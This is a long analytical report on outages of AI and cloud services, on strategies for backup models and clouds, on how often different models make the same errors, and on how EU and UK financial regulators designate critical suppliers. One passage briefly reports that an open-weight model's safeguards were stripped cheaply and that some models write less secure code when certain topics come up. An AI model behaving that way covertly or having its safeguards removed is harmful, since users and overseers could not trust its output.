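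Outside estimates of OpenAI's downtime vary widely with the method of counting. Pingoru, a website that tracks outages, adds up the hours during which OpenAI had any incident open, however minor. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) puts this at 448 of the 744 hours in July, or 60%, and at 9% in August. Its *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) gives a July figure of 40% for the API alone. Another tracker, Outage.Report, works from users' complaints and counts 22.5 hours of ChatGPT downtime in the year to 3 September (Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*), which would mean availability of about 99.7%.

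Pingoru's count is much too high as a measure of downtime, because it counts a fault in one minor feature the same as a total failure. Outage.Report's count is probably too low for businesses, since people complain when a chatbot stops but a hospital's software may just retry the request. For a hospital, the best figure would be the share of its own requests that succeeded, which it can record itself.

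Status pages can also be late or unreachable. According to Outage.Report, a ChatGPT outage on 20 August lasted 24 minutes, and OpenAI acknowledged it 39 minutes after complaints began, when it was already over. Six days earlier, an invalid security certificate kept some people from opening Anthropic's status page. During the AWS outage, customers could not open support cases for almost three hours because a system that checks accounts wrongly turned them away.

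### The outages of November 2026

In one week of November 2026, so many large organisations had technical failures that people began to suspect a single cause. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, set out what happened:

- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and office software failed worldwide, along with its AI assistant Copilot. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had been installing since the summer.
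- On 13 November, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had to hold flights because of a failure in its own systems.
- On 17 November, an internal update disrupted Apple's App Store and music service, Marriott's customers had trouble signing in, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline during maintenance.

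The government and the companies found no evidence that these failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. They had some interest in saying so, and several gave only brief explanations. But the causes they gave differ, and nobody has identified a component the organisations shared.

The outages may be more loosely connected, through organisations' rush to install security fixes. AI tools have been finding flaws faster than before, and the fixes can themselves break things. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, but Microsoft said that AI had played no part in its failure. A rush to install fixes could make outages more frequent everywhere without any one event causing several of them.

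How surprising it is to see seven organisations on the list in one week depends on how often such failures normally happen. If failures of this size occur independently and average three a week, a week with seven or more will happen by chance nearly twice a year. If they average one a week, it will happen about once in 230 years. Nobody keeps a reliable count, and the number reported rises once reporters start looking, since a sign-in problem at a hotel chain would not normally make national news.

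An OpenAI incident on the same day as a Microsoft failure is weak evidence that Microsoft caused it. On 11 November, the day of Microsoft's failure, OpenAI was investigating a login outage (OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026)). The two could be connected, since Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main hosts. But Pingoru recorded 37 OpenAI incidents in just under 25 days of October. If incidents fall at random at that rate, about three days in four will have at least one, so a large failure at Microsoft will usually coincide with some incident at OpenAI.

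The same caution applies to 3 September, when ChatGPT went down and people also reported trouble with Claude, Gemini and Grok (Chowdhury, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT down, millions locked out from the AI chatbot*). A shared supplier could explain these reports, but so could a rush of ChatGPT's users to its rivals, or unrelated faults that attracted attention because ChatGPT was down. Showing a common cause requires identifying what broke and showing that each service depended on it. OpenAI did this for its own products when it attributed their failure on 23 July to one infrastructure provider.

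### Harm outside the technology sector

The strikes in the Gulf are some of the clearest evidence that a cloud failure can disrupt other sectors. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank temporarily lost its mobile app and contact centre, and Emirates NBD had problems with telephone banking, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. First Abu Dhabi Bank also reported outages. Careem, which many residents use for taxis and food deliveries, went down and was fully working again by 3 March. Christian writes that the Careem outage disrupted the lives of millions, but gives no figures for failed payments, missed journeys or lost income.

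The October 2025 outage reached call centres through Amazon Connect, the AWS service that runs their telephone lines. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in. AWS does not report how many calls failed or whether any were to hospitals or banks. Heise's *AWS Outage* notes that the outage also affected owners of internet-connected mattresses.

There is little evidence of harm from losing an AI service in particular. The providers' notices give times and error rates, but not how many discharge letters went out late or how many staff had to do the work by hand. Press reports often rely on complaints. For example, during the July login outage, The News International's *Why is ChatGPT down?* (2026) cited about 1,560 reports on the tracking site Downdetector, against a normal level of two. Those reports show that something was wrong, but give little indication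 of how many people were affected and none of the harm to them.

The harm may well have been small so far. Most of these outages lasted less than three hours, and a doctor who can't get a draft from the software can still write the letter. The harm will be greater where a hospital no longer has the staff who used to write such letters, or where an agent stops halfway through a night's work. A hospital could check for harm by comparing patients' waits for discharge during an outage with waits at the same hour on ordinary days.

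## Can customers protect themselves by using several models or clouds?

A hospital that wants to keep producing discharge letters during the next outage can prepare three kinds of backup. It can buy the same model through a second cloud, or it can buy another provider's model. It can also run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Each helps with different failures:

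| What goes wrong | Same model, second cloud | Another provider's model | Open-weight model the customer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host cloud fails | Helps | Helps if it runs on a different host | Helps if it runs on the customer's own machines or a different host |
| The provider's login system fails | Helps if the second cloud handles login and serving itself | Helps | Helps |
| The model gives bad answers | Doesn't help | Helps in part | Helps in part |
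| A government or the provider withdraws the model | Doesn't help | Helps | Helps |
| Chips run short everywhere | Helps only with reserved capacity | Helps only with reserved capacity | Helps if the customer already has the chips |

Adding a second cloud takes the least work. The model is the same, so the hospital can keep its prompts and should get equally good letters. It needs another account, new credentials and permission to send patient data to the second cloud, and it may have to adapt its software to a slightly different interface. The backup also has to run on different machines, which is not certain if, for example, the hospital buys Claude Fable 5.2 through Microsoft as a backup for Amazon.

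Another provider's model also helps when a government order takes a model off the market, as happened to two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Using one takes more work, because people adjust their prompts to one model by trial and error, and the same prompts may produce worse letters with another. The hospital would have to revise its prompts, connect the new model to its records system and have doctors compare the two models' letters on a set of old cases. Its safety and data-protection staff would then have to approve the change.

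How quickly and fully a customer can replace one model supplier with another depends on how deeply the model is built into other software. The food delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Most outages last hours, so a backup for an embedded model is useful only if it is already built and tested.

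An open-weight model takes the most work to run. The hospital needs AI chips and staff who can operate them, and if it rents the chips from the cloud that hosts its main model, one failure can stop both. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer support. Bot Mutiny reports that they run on an American provider's infrastructure, so Airbnb still depends on another company's servers, though not Alibaba's.

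The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they are less capable than the best closed ones. In congressional testimony, Mahmood (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A model seven months behind can probably write a good discharge letter, but the gap matters more for an agent that has to work alone for hours.

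### The US defence department's move away from Claude

The US Defense Department, one of the largest customers to replace a provider's models, did so because of a dispute. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to how the military could use its models. His order gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products (Air Force Times, 2026). Anthropic's Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks.

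Predictions of how hard this would be varied widely. In February, people familiar with the dispute thought it could take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto classified networks (Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools*, 2026). Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, expected "minimal" disruption because staff used the competing models in very similar ways (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic*). Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

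Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Maven, the software company Palantir's system for intelligence analysis and targeting, used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Air Force Times reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, and others delayed the change, hoping the dispute would end.

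On 15 June, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Roytburg, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026). The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because the department's use of AI was growing so fast. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of its personnel using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. If the two-thirds includes new work that started on other models, the department may have moved much less than two-thirds of its old work.

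By September, Michael said that the migration of classified systems was about 90% complete and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre, 2026). A week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

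The whole move therefore took about seven months, longer than the deadline but much less than Saunders's estimate. It is less clear how much the switch disrupted work. The department was fighting Anthropic in court and Palantir sells Maven, so both had reasons to call the change painless. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. But one official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the department's general AI platform, which had no API and no way to build agents. A customer's losses from switching may depend as much on such tools as on the model.

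The department also had months of notice and several other frontier providers ready to supply it, and most of Anthropic's other customers did not switch. A hospital that loses its model without warning may have to compete with thousands of other customers for the same replacement.

### How often two services fail together

Downtime of 0.5%, close to what the Claude API had last summer, adds up to about 44 hours a year.

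If a second service is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at the same time 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. The hospital's expected downtime falls by a factor of 200 if it can switch instantly and the second service has enough spare capacity.

But the two services may share a network supplier, a data centre or a flawed piece of software. Suppose a tenth of each one's downtime comes from such common causes, and the rest is independent:

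- Shared causes take both down for 0.05% of the year, or 4.4 hours.
- Each service has another 0.45% of downtime of its own. These periods overlap by chance for 0.0045 × 0.0045 of the year, or about 11 minutes.

Together the hospital loses about 4.6 hours, of which 96% comes from shared causes. This is still nine-tenths less than with one service, but about twenty times the 13 minutes that independence would give. The result is very sensitive to the shared fraction:

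| Share of downtime with a common cause | Both services down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 30% | 13 hours |

Shared causes take down both services at once more often than coincidence does if they account for more than about 0.5% of each service's downtime. Adding a third service does little to prevent these shared outages. If a tenth of each service's downtime comes from causes that affect all three, the third service saves the hospital only about 11 minutes of downtime a year. The hospital would do better to find out what its first two services have in common.

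Nobody publishes the shared fraction for any pair of AI services. A hospital could log when each service fails, but shared failures may be too rare for a few years of data to give a good estimate. It could also ask its suppliers which hosts and networks they use, though they may not answer.

Switching also takes time. If the 44 hours come as 20 outages of a little over two hours each, and the hospital needs half an hour to notice each one and switch, it still loses ten hours a year. For this hospital, automating the switch would save more time than eliminating every shared cause. It could also send a few per cent of its letters to the backup every day, so that staff discover an expired password or an outdated prompt before they need the backup.

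### When everyone switches at once

The calculation assumes that the backup has spare capacity, but AI chips are expensive, so providers try to keep them busy. Suppose three providers carry equal loads, and each normally uses 80% of its capacity. If one fails and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those faces demand equal to 120% of its capacity, and one in six requests across the market goes unanswered.

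To absorb the failure, all three would have to use no more than two-thirds of their capacity on an ordinary day. Electricity grids keep such a margin under the N-1 criterion, which requires a system to keep working after losing any one major component. AI providers have no such obligation, and a provider that left a third of its chips idle would have higher costs than its competitors.

The actual rush may be worse than in the example, because software often automatically retries failed requests, so the surviving services receive some requests several times. In the AWS outage of October 2025, a similar flood of renewal requests kept AWS's own server system from recovering.

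The same shortage can affect a customer who keeps the same model but switches clouds. If Amazon's data centres fail, a hospital using Claude on Bedrock might turn to Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic would already be moving its direct customers' requests from Amazon to Google and its other hosts, so the hospital would compete with those customers for the same spare chips.

A hospital can improve its chances by reserving capacity with its second provider, but it then pays all year for something it may need for two days. It could also fall back on a smaller model, which usually needs fewer chips per letter. The drafts would be rougher, but doctors might reasonably prefer them to having no draft at all.

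### Different models, same mistakes

Two services can both be working and still give the same wrong answer. This matters if the hospital uses a second model to check the first, or replaces a model because it made a dangerous mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They used two existing sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other 349 models and 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. This leaves out questions that either model got right, which matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being correct.

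In the first set, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing among them would have produced a match a third of the time. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. According to the study's regression on the first set, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. A hospital that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less variety than it hoped.

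Some of this agreement may come from errors in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's mistakes because it makes fewer. The study also measured hiring decisions, where this problem is smaller but judgements are more subjective. Twenty models rated 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. Where human ratings were available, the models again tended to depart from them in the same direction.

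Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Part of the difference is harmless, since some applicants are presumably unqualified and every employer should reject them.

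Two studies from 2026 found that different models often make the same mistakes. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In that study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. It isn't surprising that a vote including weaker models did worse than the best one, but it would have done better if the weaker models had made different mistakes.

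None of these studies measures outages. A backup that shares most of the first model's misconceptions can still write the hospital's letters while the first is down. But to catch a wrong dose in a letter, a pharmacist or a check against the prescription record is probably a better safeguard than a second model.

### Legal rights to switch clouds

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch providers and bans charges for switching from 12 January 2027. It also binds providers outside the EU that serve customers there, as the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper explains in *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. Providers can still impose a proportionate penalty on customers who leave a fixed-term contract early, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

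The law helps customers who switch clouds more than those who want to use two. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a provider can still charge for moving data out when a customer uses several clouds in parallel, as a working backup requires. But in the view of the law firm Taylor Wessing, except for the most basic services, such as rented servers, the old provider need not ensure that what the customer moves will work on the new cloud.

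For AI inference, transfer fees may not be the main obstacle to switching. Drafting a discharge letter, for example, requires only a few pages of notes, which cost little to send. Reworking prompts, repeating tests and renewing approvals cost more. Customers also have no right to take the model with their data, because it belongs to its provider. The rules may also change, since the EU is negotiating amendments to the Data Act, including its provisions on switching (Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*).

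Britain approached the same problem through competition law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry into the cloud market in October 2023. It found that customers faced technical and commercial barriers to switching, and that Microsoft and AWS together received up to 70% of British customers' cloud spending, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. The final decision in July 2025 recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page. That status would let the CMA impose binding rules on the companies' pricing and on how their services work with those of other providers.

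Tech Policy Press reports that on 31 March 2026 the CMA accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on data-transfer fees and interoperability. The CMA opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software but chose not to prioritise one into either company's cloud infrastructure. That decision surprised the law firm Macfarlanes (*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*).

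AI played only a small part in the inquiry. The authority thought AI's influence on cloud competition was still limited but expected it to grow, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. Even if the commitments work perfectly, they make it easier to leave a cloud but don't add chips at the one the customer moves to.

### Open-weight models and the security objection

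A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of these problems. It doesn't depend on a provider's login or spare cloud capacity, and nobody outside can switch off its copy. But in November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees warned American companies against relying on the Chinese models that dominate the open-weight field. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company.

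The report makes several different objections, and they do not all apply equally to a fallback.

One objection is that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Bot Mutiny repeats the report's example of independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a serious objection to letting such a model write software or act as an agent in a hospital's network. It is weaker when the model drafts a letter on a machine with no outside connection and a doctor reads the letter before signing it.

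The hospital would also depend on others for newer versions of the model. Developers are tightening their licences for large commercial users, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The hospital could keep running a copy it had already downloaded, but it might not get a newer one. This is a smaller risk for the hospital, which uses the model only a few days a year, than for Airbnb, whose Qwen-based assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.

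The chairmen also object that people can easily remove the models' safeguards. Someone reduced the refusal rate of the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This helps attackers, but the weights are already public, so a hospital does not increase the danger by keeping a copy.

Companies can adapt and rename a model, which makes it hard to trace. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only when an outside developer identified it. A hospital may therefore have a Chinese model in its software without knowing it. The report recommends a standard for recording where models come from.

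It also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). If Congress agreed, some of the organisations that most need a fallback would lose the best ones available. Bot Mutiny reports that in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the top American open-weight model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

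Companies had argued against a ban on Chinese open-weight models months before the report appeared. In July, nearly 200 American startups warned that a ban would put hundreds of them out of business and leave the market to Anthropic, according to *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta also wrote to the government that premature regulation of open models would stifle competition and push innovation abroad, according to *No Barriers Can Stop Open-source AI Tide* (2026) in the Chinese official newspaper Science and Technology Daily. These companies have commercial interests in open models, and their arguments about competition do not address the worry about hidden behaviour.

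The two sides agree more about building American alternatives. The chairmen want a national open-weight initiative, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) also argues for American open weights. A good American model would remove much of the security objection, but a hospital would still have to buy the chips and find people to run them.

### What a careful customer cannot arrange alone

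A large bank can reserve capacity with a second provider, test its backup every week and keep an open-weight model on its own machines. But it still can't see which companies its suppliers rely on, so it may pay for two services that fail together. Its plan also depends on what other customers do. If most Claude customers choose GPT-6 Astra as their backup, each customer's plan will work in a test but may fail when they all need it at once.

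The bank also has too little reason to pay for backups. If its payment system stops for an afternoon, shops lose sales and their suppliers get paid late, but the bank counts mainly its own losses. Suppose a backup costs £3 million a year and prevents expected annual losses of £2 million to the bank and £5 million to everyone else. Buying it would benefit society overall but lose the bank £1 million a year. One way to address this is to require reserve capacity.

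A small clinic has even less choice. It buys a finished product from a software company, which picks the model, the cloud and any backup. The clinic can ask what happens when the model stops working, but it may have no other supplier to switch to if the answer is unsatisfactory.

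## How did bank regulators come to designate outside suppliers?

In the early 1960s, banks began sending their bookkeeping to other companies' computers, which left a gap in supervision. A regulator can order a bank to correct its own ledger, but may have no right even to see a ledger that another company keeps. In that case, it can only urge the bank to put pressure on its supplier.

### The right to inspect a bank's suppliers

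In the early 1960s, a computer cost more than most small American banks could afford. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 (originally the Bank Service Corporation Act) let several banks own a data-processing company together. To keep the records within examiners' reach, it also let a bank's federal regulator regulate and examine work that another company does for the bank, to the same extent as if the bank did it on its own premises.

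Suppose a bank in Ohio pays a company in Texas to calculate the interest on its savings accounts. Examiners can go to Texas and check the calculation. Under the Act as it now stands, the bank must also tell its regulator about the contract within 30 days.

Nobody has to designate the Texas company first. The power applies to the work a supplier does for a bank, so it covers a new supplier as soon as a bank hires one. But the Act sets no special standards for a supplier that serves hundreds of banks, and examiners have to choose which suppliers to visit. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that April, when banks had already been using Amazon's cloud for years.

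### Financial market utilities, and a request to add the clouds

The United States first designated shared financial infrastructure after the 2008 crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, designate a financial market utility as systemically important. Financial market utilities are companies that run the systems through which financial firms pay one another or settle trades. Two-thirds of the council's members must agree, including the chair. They consider the value of the transactions the utility handles, its exposure to the firms it deals with, its links to other utilities and the damage its failure would do.

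In July 2012, the council designated eight utilities, including CLS Bank, which settles currency trades, and the Options Clearing Corporation, which stands between the buyers and sellers of options. A designated utility has to meet risk-management standards, undergo an annual examination and tell its supervisor before it makes changes that could materially affect its risks. The supervisor can also examine suppliers whose services are integral to the utility's operation.

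In August 2019, two Democratic members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin to have the council designate Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud in the same way. A month earlier, Capital One, a large bank that kept its data on AWS, had disclosed the theft of personal data on about 106 million people.

The council did not designate any of the three. The law was a poor fit, since it defines a utility as a company that manages or operates a system for transferring, clearing or settling transactions among financial firms. A cloud can host such a system without operating it. The Capital One theft was also an awkward argument for designation, because closer supervision of Amazon might not have prevented it. The thief got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured, and a federal regulator fined the bank $80 million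 in 2020.

The US Treasury later studied banks' use of the cloud, and in 2023 it helped set up a group of officials and executives to work on the risks. The group had no new powers over cloud providers.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Britain was slow to act on a problem it had already identified. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, has monitored dependence on outside suppliers since 2017 and on cloud providers since 2018, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024).

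Also in 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and locked many of them out of their accounts. Parliament's Treasury Committee then investigated computer failures at financial firms. Its 2019 report found a "considerable case for the regulation" of cloud providers, as A-Team Insight reported.

In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies could endanger financial stability unless regulators oversaw them directly. That September, a senior Bank official said the companies might have to meet minimum standards and undergo tests, according to Reuters' *Big Tech cloud services could face resilience test, says Bank of England* (2021).

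Rules already made each bank responsible for its own suppliers, but no bank could see how many of its rivals relied on the same ones.

Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025. They did not yet apply to any company, because the Treasury had not designated one. During the AWS outage of October 2025, Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, wrote to ask why it had not (Computer Weekly, 2025). The Treasury made the first designations nine months later.

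### How the EU's regime works

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It starts by requiring every bank, insurer or other financial firm it covers to keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology (ICT), the law's term for everything from rented servers to market-data feeds.

In the register, a firm records which of its functions each service supports and how hard the supplier would be to replace, from easily substitutable to not substitutable. For services that support critical or important functions, it must also list the subcontractors that underpin them. The registers therefore include some fourth parties that a bank would otherwise overlook, but only as far as the bank and its suppliers report them accurately.

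National regulators pass the registers to three EU bodies, which supervise banking (the European Banking Authority, or EBA), insurance and pensions (EIOPA), and securities and markets (ESMA). These bodies then assess how critical each supplier is. DORA gives them four criteria:

- how badly a large failure of the supplier would affect financial services, given how many firms it serves and the assets they hold;
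- how important those firms are to the financial system;
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors;
- how hard the supplier is to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving data and work would be difficult.

The assessment has two stages. The first mostly compares figures with thresholds that the European Commission set in a 2024 regulation, which divides financial firms into categories such as banks and insurers. The measures include the share of firms in a category that use the supplier for critical or important functions, and the share of the category's assets that those firms hold, each with a threshold of 10%. Assets matter because a supplier can serve hundreds of small brokers and still support little of the sector's business.

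Suppliers that pass the first stage go on to a second, which relies more on judgement. The authorities consider, for example, how severe an interruption would be and whether many firms depend on the same subcontractors. They don't designate banks that provide technology to other banks, or companies that serve only their own corporate group. A supplier they don't designate can ask to be designated.

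Before the authorities designate a company, they tell it the result of the assessment. It then has six weeks to send a reasoned statement objecting or adding information. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round, which ended on 18 November 2025 with the publication of a list of 19 companies:

| Main business with financial firms | Companies designated in the EU |
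|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data-centre buildings | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Software and financial data | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk, SAP |

Each company's lead overseer is whichever of the three bodies supervises the largest share of the assets held by the company's financial customers. The overseer can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes to security or subcontracting. A designated company based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms may no longer use its services.

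The overseer can penalize a company only for withholding information, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on what it has fixed. The penalty is up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A company with annual turnover of €200 billion could pay up to about €5.5 million a day, or roughly €1 billion over six months.

A company that answers every question but rejects a recommendation, such as one to repair its backup power, is not fined. It has 60 days to say that it will comply or explain why it won't. If it refuses to respond or its explanation is inadequate, the overseer can make that public. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend the service or end their contracts with the company.

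### How the UK's regime works

In Britain the Treasury, a government department, decides which suppliers to designate. Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which Parliament added in 2023, lets the Treasury designate a supplier if it thinks a failure of the supplier's services "could threaten the stability of, or confidence in," the UK financial system. It must consider how material those services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of financial firms use them.

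The section sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't mention substitutability, although the regulators consider substitutability before they recommend a company. The test is broader because it includes confidence in the financial system. A failure that stopped people from paying by card for a day might not make any bank insolvent, but it could still make customers doubt that they can get their money.

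The Treasury usually acts on a recommendation from the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. The Treasury writes to the company, which normally has three months to respond, and aims to decide within another three. It designates a company by making regulations that neither house of Parliament debates or approves. It can later remove the designation by a similar process.

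The Treasury designated four companies as critical third parties with effect from 13 July 2026. The FCA lists them as Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. All four groups were already on the EU's list.

The law does not limit how many suppliers can be designated, and HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* leaves room for more. The Treasury Committee has said the government may eventually need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

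A designated company has to follow six fundamental rules:

1. Conduct its business with integrity.
2. Act with due skill, care and diligence.
3. Act prudently.
4. Have effective risk strategies and risk-management systems.
5. Organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively.
6. Deal openly and cooperatively with the regulators, and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to know.

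The PRA's rules for banks include nearly the same six rules, plus two that the regulators left out for outside suppliers. Those two require a bank to hold adequate financial resources and to prepare for its own orderly failure. The UK regime for suppliers is therefore about keeping services running, and a cloud provider that borrowed too much could meet every resilience standard until it ran out of money.

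The company must meet more detailed requirements for its systemic services, those whose failure could threaten the financial system. It must manage risks from its own suppliers, control changes to its systems and, within a year of designation, map the people, technology and facilities that each service needs. It must test whether it could keep each service going through severe but plausible disruption, and rehearse its incident response with a sample of its customers. It must also assess its own compliance within three months of designation and then every year.

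When a serious incident occurs, the company must send the regulators and affected customers an initial report, updates and a final report. The regulators can also require a section 166 report, in which an expert collects information from inside the company (Claims Journal, 2024).

If a company breaks the rules, the regulators can order it to do or stop doing something, or criticise it in public. They can also restrict or ban its services to financial firms, but they cannot fine it.

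A ban would be hard to use. If the regulators barred Amazon from serving British banks next month, they would cause much the same disruption they are trying to prevent, and Amazon knows that. They could more plausibly bar it from taking on new financial customers, or set conditions on one service. The last resort under DORA has the same weakness.

Designation might also make banks complacent, because a bank could treat it as an official seal of quality and move still more of its work to a designated company. The regulators forbid designated companies to suggest that they have official approval, and the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that designation is not authorisation. Banks also remain responsible for their suppliers. ICAEW's *Resilience of banking* explains that banks have to identify their important services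 and set the longest interruption they could tolerate for each.

The two regimes overlap in whom they cover but differ in how they work:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Three European supervisory bodies | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice |
| Test | Four criteria, with numerical thresholds in the first stage | Whether a failure could threaten financial stability or confidence |
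| Time to object | Six weeks | Usually three months |
| Companies designated | 19 | 4 |
| Who must report an outage | Financial firms | The supplier, as well as the firms |
| Fines on suppliers | For obstructing oversight | None |
| Last resort | Order financial firms to stop using the service | Restrict or ban the supplier's services to financial firms |

The EU's method is easier to predict, because a company can estimate from its own customer list whether it is near a threshold. But the method depends on thousands of registers being accurate, and it will be slow to identify a supplier whose importance grows quickly. The UK Treasury can designate a company without waiting for it to reach a 10% share, or even for the regulators to recommend it, though it designated none in the first 18 months.

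### The London outage of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, 99 days after the British designations took effect, Google Cloud lost one of its three availability zones in London. Its final report, Google Cloud (2026), explains the cause in unusual detail.

The building had two mains supplies, A and B, with batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes while diesel generators started. On 14 October, a routine generator test had revealed problems, and supply B needed repairs. Staff disconnected supply B by opening a circuit breaker, which left the whole building on supply A.

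At 6:53 a.m. on 20 October, an underground cable outside the site failed and cut supply A. Two controllers, one of them a backup, were meant to start the generators if both supplies lost voltage. But their sensors measured supply B on the street side of the open breaker, where the line was still live. Both controllers ran the same program, which did not check whether the breaker was open, so both treated supply B as available and neither started the generators.

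Staff tried to remotely switch the building to another supply, but the same false reading blocked the command. The batteries had run down by 7:00 a.m. By 8:20 a.m., a standby grid connection had restored power to the computer halls.

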